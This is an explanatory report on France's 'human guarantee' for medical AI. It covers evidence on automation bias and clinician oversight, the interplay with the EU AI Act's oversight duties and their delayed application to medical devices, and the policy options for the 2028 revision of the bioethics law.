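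Suppose spinal fractures make up 5% of cases and the software misses one in five of them. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is only 1%, and a sample of 30 random files would include at least one missed fracture about 26% of the time. A college that instead pulled the files of 30 patients with a confirmed spinal fracture would almost certainly find one. Complaints, adverse events and cases in which the doctor overruled the software are also sensible places to look. But a college cannot estimate the software's overall error rate from files chosen in this way, so it needs random files too.

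### Necessary but insufficient

For a master's thesis in medical ethics, *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé*, Allouche (2021) interviewed seven designers of AI tools and health professionals. Allouche concluded that the human guarantee was necessary but insufficient. It gave the doctor's supervisory role a concrete form and was a first step towards public trust, but it only partly protected doctors and patients and did not settle who is responsible for an error.

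Seven interviews can bring out concerns that a lawmaker might overlook, but not how common those concerns are or whether colleges prevent harm. The participants already knew AI well, and none took part as a patient. Allouche presented the thesis in June 2021, before Parliament passed the law. In the acknowledgements, Allouche thanks Gruson as someone who inspires vocations.

Later guidance supports the doubts about responsibility. *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide by the HAS and the CNIL, states that a professional remains fully responsible even when AI assists with the act. The lawyer Lina Williatte, quoted by France Assos Santé, adds that a doctor could also be liable for *not* using a tool of proven value. A doctor who disagrees with good software therefore takes a legal risk whether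 or not they follow it, and a college that meets two months later cannot help with that decision.

### Do clinicians tell patients?

AI is already common in French hospitals. Renner and colleagues cite a July 2025 survey by the public hospitals' federation in which 65% of the 110 responding hospitals were using AI in their routine work. Hospitals interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, but the duty to inform must already apply to many examinations.

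No French survey appears to have measured how often clinicians comply with the duty to inform patients, and the available anecdotes are not reassuring. At a workshop in Rennes in December 2024, patient representatives said they were surprised at how many hospitals used AI. Representatives at the Corsican meeting asked what their hospital told patients, whether consent was necessary and what would happen if someone refused. These representatives sit on hospital committees, so ordinary patients probably know less. Hélène Marin, Ethik-IA's executive director, called informing patients a real challenge for health organisations and planned to work on it in 2025, four years after the law.

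Oralien is a better example. The director who reported the hygiene results said that his staff had informed residents with pictograms and easy-to-read documents and sought consent from them or their legal representatives. That was manageable in a small programme with one known tool. A hospital with algorithms in its scanners, laboratory machines and record systems first needs a list of those algorithms.

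The draft guide has chapters on informing patients, human control and keeping a record of AI use. Its standard recommendations are not binding, but an auditor or a court may refer to them. Records would help an inspector, who otherwise has little way of knowing what a patient was told.

### When the advice is wrong

Most patients' files will never reach a college, and several experiments have tested how well the clinician's final control protects them.

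In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

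A 2025 randomised trial found a smaller effect with a chatbot. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Training is the usual remedy for automation bias, but it was not enough here, as all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to assess its output critically.

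The 2021 law requires designers to make their algorithms explainable, but explanations do not solve the problem either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on written cases. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, their accuracy still fell by 9 points.

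Routine use of AI may also weaken the skills that supervision needs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it threatens the second opinion and the college, which both rely on doctors who can still judge a case without AI.

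However, there is good evidence that doctors often do better with AI. The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas; one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the MASAI trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work in the AI group. The trial's 2026 follow-up found that AI-supported screening had caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, with no rise in false alarms.

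MASAI is the strongest challenge to a simple version of the human guarantee, because most women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two and the programme still found more cancers. This result is compatible with the experiments on automation bias, where researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a good screening tool would be, to see what doctors do when it fails. A doctor can benefit from AI on average and still be poor at catching its mistakes, so there is a case for outside checks even where AI improves care.

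A study in Kenya suggests how many files those checks may need to cover. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians at 15 clinics with and without an OpenAI-based assistant that warned them of possible errors during visits. Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. OpenAI took part in the research, so it too had an interest in the result. The reviewers read 5,666 files, which would take a French college reviewing 30 every two months about 31 years.

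## How do European rules and the 2026 review affect the guarantee?

The AI Act, the European Union's general regulation on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software. This requirement overlaps with the human guarantee but does not include sample checks or second medical opinions. In December 2026 it did not yet apply to medical devices. When French legislators next revise the bioethics law, now planned for 2028, they must therefore decide how much of the guarantee to leave to European law.

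### Oversight under the AI Act

A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment, such as a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans.

Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A radiologist must be able to understand the program's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its marks correctly, and ignore or override them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is weak protection by itself, since trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still followed bad advice.

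Article 26 binds whoever uses the system professionally, usually the hospital or a self-employed doctor. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use and alert the maker if they suspect a serious risk.

These articles come closest to the part of Opinion 129 that left final control to the professional, but they only ensure that a radiologist *can* overrule the software. They don't give the patient a second opinion or require a hospital to re-read 30 old scans. A maker could include periodic sample reviews in its instructions, which the hospital would then have to follow, but few makers have a commercial reason to do so.

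| Rule | Who is bound | When | Main duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 14 | Makers | Design, before sale | Make oversight and override possible | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, article 26 | Hospitals and professionals | During use | Assign competent overseers and monitor the system | Same ceiling, but each state decides how far public bodies can be fined |
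| Article L. 4001-3 | Professionals and designers | No fixed time | Inform patients, share results, make the algorithm explainable | None of its own |
| Opinion 129, section 6.2 | Not specified | Before and after the decision | Sample checks, second opinion, final human control | None proposed |

The fine is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower one for small companies. Patients can complain to the supervisory authority, but the act does not give them compensation.

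French law goes further than the AI Act on informing patients. The act requires users of some high-risk systems to tell the people concerned, but only for a separate list of sensitive uses, such as emergency triage and decisions on eligibility for public health services. The list does not include medical devices as such, so the act does not require a radiologist to tell a patient about the tumour-marking program. The act's right to an explanation of an individual decision has the same limit. Another article, in force since August 2026, requires that people who talk to a chatbot be told it is a machine, but it does not cover a patient whose doctor consults a chatbot privately.

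If Parliament repealed article L. 4001-3 as redundant, professionals would no longer have a specific duty to tell most patients about AI. The article's clause on explainability is less secure under EU law than its clauses on what professionals tell patients and colleagues. It binds designers, whom the AI Act already regulates, and EU law leaves member states little room to add their own conditions for selling a product that meets European standards. The other clauses concern medical practice, where France has more freedom.

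### A later start for medical devices

The AI Act, as adopted, set 2 August 2027 as the date its high-risk rules would start to apply to medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 August 2028. Products already on sale when the rules start will generally be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

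In December 2025, the Commission made another proposal that matters more for the guarantee. As part of a reform of medical-device law, it proposed moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list that covers cars and aircraft. The high-risk rules do not apply directly to products in that part. The Commission takes the act's requirements for *systems* into account when it writes detailed rules under each sector's law.

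Device law might thus reimpose a version of article 14 on makers of medical AI. Article 26 would not return in the same way, because it sets duties for users rather than requirements for systems. If the reform passes in that form, a hospital could lose the European duty to appoint a competent overseer before that duty takes effect. The Commission argues that makers should not have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. This is reasonable for product design, but it is a weaker argument for dropping the duties of hospitals, which device law hardly covers.

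### Did the French idea shape international rules?

The best evidence of French influence is in the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which recommends a "human warranty" under its principle of responsibility and accountability. Under this warranty, patients and clinicians evaluate AI during its development and use. Regulators apply their principles by setting points of human supervision before and after the algorithm does its work, and professionals, patients and designers discuss where those points should be.

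The WHO's term "human warranty" is almost certainly a translation of *garantie humaine*. English-language work on AI normally uses "human oversight" or "human in the loop", and a warranty in ordinary English is a seller's promise about a product. The WHO's version also resembles the French one in content, especially in the role for patients and the checks after deployment. But the WHO added supervision during development and left out the second medical opinion on request. Its guidance is not binding, so the French influence here is limited to advice.

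The claim about the AI Act is harder to support. Gérard Leseul, one of four members of Parliament who evaluated the 2021 law, said in June 2026 that French ethical thinking had helped shape the European framework. He did not name a French text or describe how it had influenced the drafters. His remark appears in *Examen du rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026), the minutes of OPECST, Parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. Gruson has also presented article 14 as European recognition of the human guarantee.

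Opinion 129 predates the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group on AI published in April 2019, which list human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements. But the idea that people should supervise automated systems was already common in engineering and in debates on autonomous weapons. Article 14 also covers AI used in recruitment, policing and border control, so a French principle for health care is an unlikely model for it. Article 14 includes neither of the two procedures that made the French proposal distinctive. Without drafting documents that cite the CCNE or Ethik-IA, the similarity does not establish that the French proposal influenced Article 14.

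France has a better claim to have inspired an older European rule. Its 1978 data-protection act restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, and legal scholars trace the similar rule in the EU's 1995 data-protection directive to that act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation descends from the directive. Ethik-IA played no part in the 1978 act, which predates the group by forty years.

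### From Opinion 141 to Opinion 153

The CCNE returned to AI in Opinion 141, on medical diagnosis. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, had raised the subject with the pilot committee for digital ethics (CNPEN) in a letter of 15 July 2019. Because it involved both bioethics and digital ethics, CCNE and CNPEN (2023) wrote a joint opinion. They adopted it on 24 November 2022 (CCNE, *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*), fifteen months too late to affect the 2021 law.

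The committees released the opinion on 10 January 2023, with seven points of vigilance and sixteen recommendations. *Substitution humaine, risque de sélection, accès économique*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that they had adopted it unanimously and that their worries included machines replacing people, the selection of patients, and unequal access for economic reasons. The committees accepted AI as an aid to diagnosis, on condition that humans keep control at every stage of care.

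Opinion 141 kept the central idea of Opinion 129, issued in 2018, but limited it to diagnosis, where a rule is much easier to apply than across all digital uses. The joint opinion also gave more attention to the risks of AI.

The CCNE took that shift further in Opinion 153, *Questions de bioéthique pour les générations futures*, published in December 2026 after the year's public consultation and meant as a "compass" for the next bioethics law. The CCNE's announcement, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), describes two main directions: continuing to question scientific progress, and starting to think about what determines people's health. It lists AI and digital tools among those determinants, along with climate, the environment, food and financial constraints, and calls for assessing their potential risks and for prevention.

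In 2018 the committee's first proposal on digital health was to make its spread a priority. Eight years later it presents AI partly as something that may itself harm or improve people's health. This view fits chatbots that people consult at home, where no doctor is present to exercise final control. The announcement does not mention the human guarantee, but it covers seven fields in a few paragraphs and says little about safeguards in any of them, so the omission does not show that the committee has abandoned the principle.

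### AI in the 2026 consultation

The consultation took place in the first half of 2026. By the CCNE's count, about 20,000 people attended 330 events, and the committee held 118 national hearings. More than 1,000 experts took part in seminars. "Digital technology, artificial intelligence and health" was one of ten themes, and a representative of the committee told the Assemblée nationale that AI and health had drawn great interest.

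The participants chose to take part, and their interest does not necessarily mean that they support a particular rule. In its summary report, the CCNE (2026) warned that they do not represent the population and that readers should interpret their opinions accordingly. It added that the opinions in the report were not its own position.

The consultation did include a citizens' committee of 30 people who were drawn by lot and had not volunteered in this way, but the organisers gave it other subjects. The committee's report, *Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique* (2026), from the CCNE and the CESE (the state's economic, social and environmental council), deals with open access to genetic tests and how far medicine should go in treating patients. Legislators therefore cannot learn from it whether informed citizens would accept, for example, AI screening with fewer human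 readers.

### Parliament's own evaluation

The 2021 law required OPECST to evaluate it within four years. The office adopted its report on 25 June 2026, about ten months late, after some forty hearings. It found that the law's treatment of AI was still "balbutiante" (rudimentary), and that the law had only established a right to information for patients and professionals where a medical device includes AI. Dominique Voynet, another of the four members, told the meeting that the law had changed the other fields it covered but not AI, whose use had exploded after Parliament examined the bill.

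This fairly describes what article L. 4001-3 does for patients, although it omits the clause on explainability. The explanation is less complete. Chatbots did spread after 2021, but new technology does not explain why the law omits sample checks, second opinions and a rule on decisions based solely on an algorithm. Parliament already had the CCNE's proposals for the first two and had removed the Senate's rule on the third.

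OPECST drew five ethical requirements from the work of the digital ethics committee: explainable models, informed patients, clear responsibilities, effective human control, and respect for consent and privacy. Leseul said that AI could not replace the professional's decision and that final responsibility must always remain with the professional. He also said that more and more professionals use chatbots to help with decisions, notably on prescriptions. The next step could be "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. Such systems might coordinate appointments or follow patients over long periods.

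Six of the 82 recommendations concern AI. Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026), in *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, list them as follows:

- **75:** develop European technological sovereignty in AI, to protect the EU's values and end dependence on large foreign companies;
- **76:** help professionals to respect the ethical framework by spreading good-practice guidance;
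- **77:** strengthen initial and continuing training in AI for everyone who works in health;
- **78:** regularly reassess whether the rules on medical liability still suit the technology;
- **79:** keep adapting methods for evaluating AI, notably with minimum technical specifications for systems used in medical procedures that the HAS assesses;
- **80:** publish an annual summary of what French authorities have done in health care to monitor and enforce the AI Act.

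None of them would amend article L. 4001-3 or put effective human control into French law, even though OPECST considers it essential. The most practical are 79 and 80. The HAS evaluates an AI device directly only if its maker seeks reimbursement, which makers do for only a very small minority of the digital tools used in care. It can reach others through hospital certification and its assessments of medical procedures, so minimum specifications would extend its influence. An annual summary would at least show whether any hospital inspections had taken place.

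Recommendation 77 responds to a problem that the CCNE identified in 2018. OPECST's hearings revealed a "worrying" delay in training future health professionals. Training may help them use AI well, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that it cannot replace outside checks.

Recommendation 78 comes as European liability law is changing. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It narrows the gap that the CCNE's working group described for algorithms that keep learning after they are sold. A producer that argues nobody could have discovered a defect must generally show that this was true for as long as it controlled the product, for example through updates. Victims must still prove damage, and the directive doesn't settle when it is careless for a doctor to follow the software.

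### Choices for the 2028 revision

**One option is to leave oversight to European law.** OPECST's recommendations lean towards this, since they rely on training, guidance and enforcement of the AI Act. With a single European standard, makers would not have to redesign their software for France, and existing guidance could give hospitals the details. The HAS and the CNIL consulted on their draft guide from 5 March to 16 April 2026, according to *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026), a notice from AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals.

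But this choice depends on European rules that start in August 2028 at the earliest under the May agreement. Those rules may never bind hospitals if the Commission's reform of device law passes. The choice would also leave out sample checks and second opinions, and Parliament would have to keep the French duty to inform patients.

One possible change is to widen article L. 4001-3 to cover generative and agentic AI. Voynet expected AI to take up more of the next law, but neither she nor the six recommendations set out what that law should contain. So far, public bodies have dealt with generative AI through guidance, such as HAS's guide for professionals. *Premières clefs d'usage de l'IA générative en santé* (2025) describes how HAS prepared that guide.

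The simplest amendment would apply the duty to any AI that a professional uses for prevention, diagnosis or care, whether or not it is a medical device. The duty would then cover a doctor who asks a general chatbot about a prescription. It would need a threshold so that doctors don't have to mention minor uses, such as correcting the spelling in a letter. Hospitals would also need to know which of their technology contains AI, because, as HAS and CNIL (2026) point out, some AI built into devices and other technology is hard to notice.

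The present duty needs different wording for AI agents, because it begins when a professional decides to use a device for a medical act. For example, an agent might message a patient every day after surgery and decide when to alert the hospital. The professional decides once to use the agent, which then makes dozens of small decisions. The patient should know this at the start and have a way to reach a person. The right to contact a human at any time, which was too broad in Opinion 129's summary, would make sense here.

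One option is to write the missing parts of the guarantee into law. The CCNE proposed this in 2018, and Ethik-IA has campaigned for it. The Senate supported a weaker version in 2021. OPECST supports effective human control as an ethical requirement, which is not an endorsement of the CCNE's full mechanism.

European law leaves room for such a step. The main duties in Article 26 do not affect other obligations that national law places on users. France could therefore require hospitals to review samples of cases, as long as it did not make the review a condition for selling the software. A useful law would specify who reviews the cases, how many they read and whether they must publish the results. It would also have to let small practices share a review panel, since a GP working alone cannot assemble one.

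The guarantee takes up doctors' time, and a badly designed rule could waste the benefits of AI. A duty to have two people read every mammogram would have ruled out the approach that found more cancers in the Swedish trial. Sample checks would still allow that approach, because they take place after the care and cover only some of the files. Second opinions on request would take little time if few patients asked for one, but nobody knows how many would.

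Parliament could combine these options by leaving product design to the EU, extending the duty to inform patients to chatbots, and requiring hospitals to check samples. Timing may be the greater difficulty. A presidential election is due in 2027, earlier revisions of the bioethics law have run late, and OPECST already recommends updating its report before the next revision begins.
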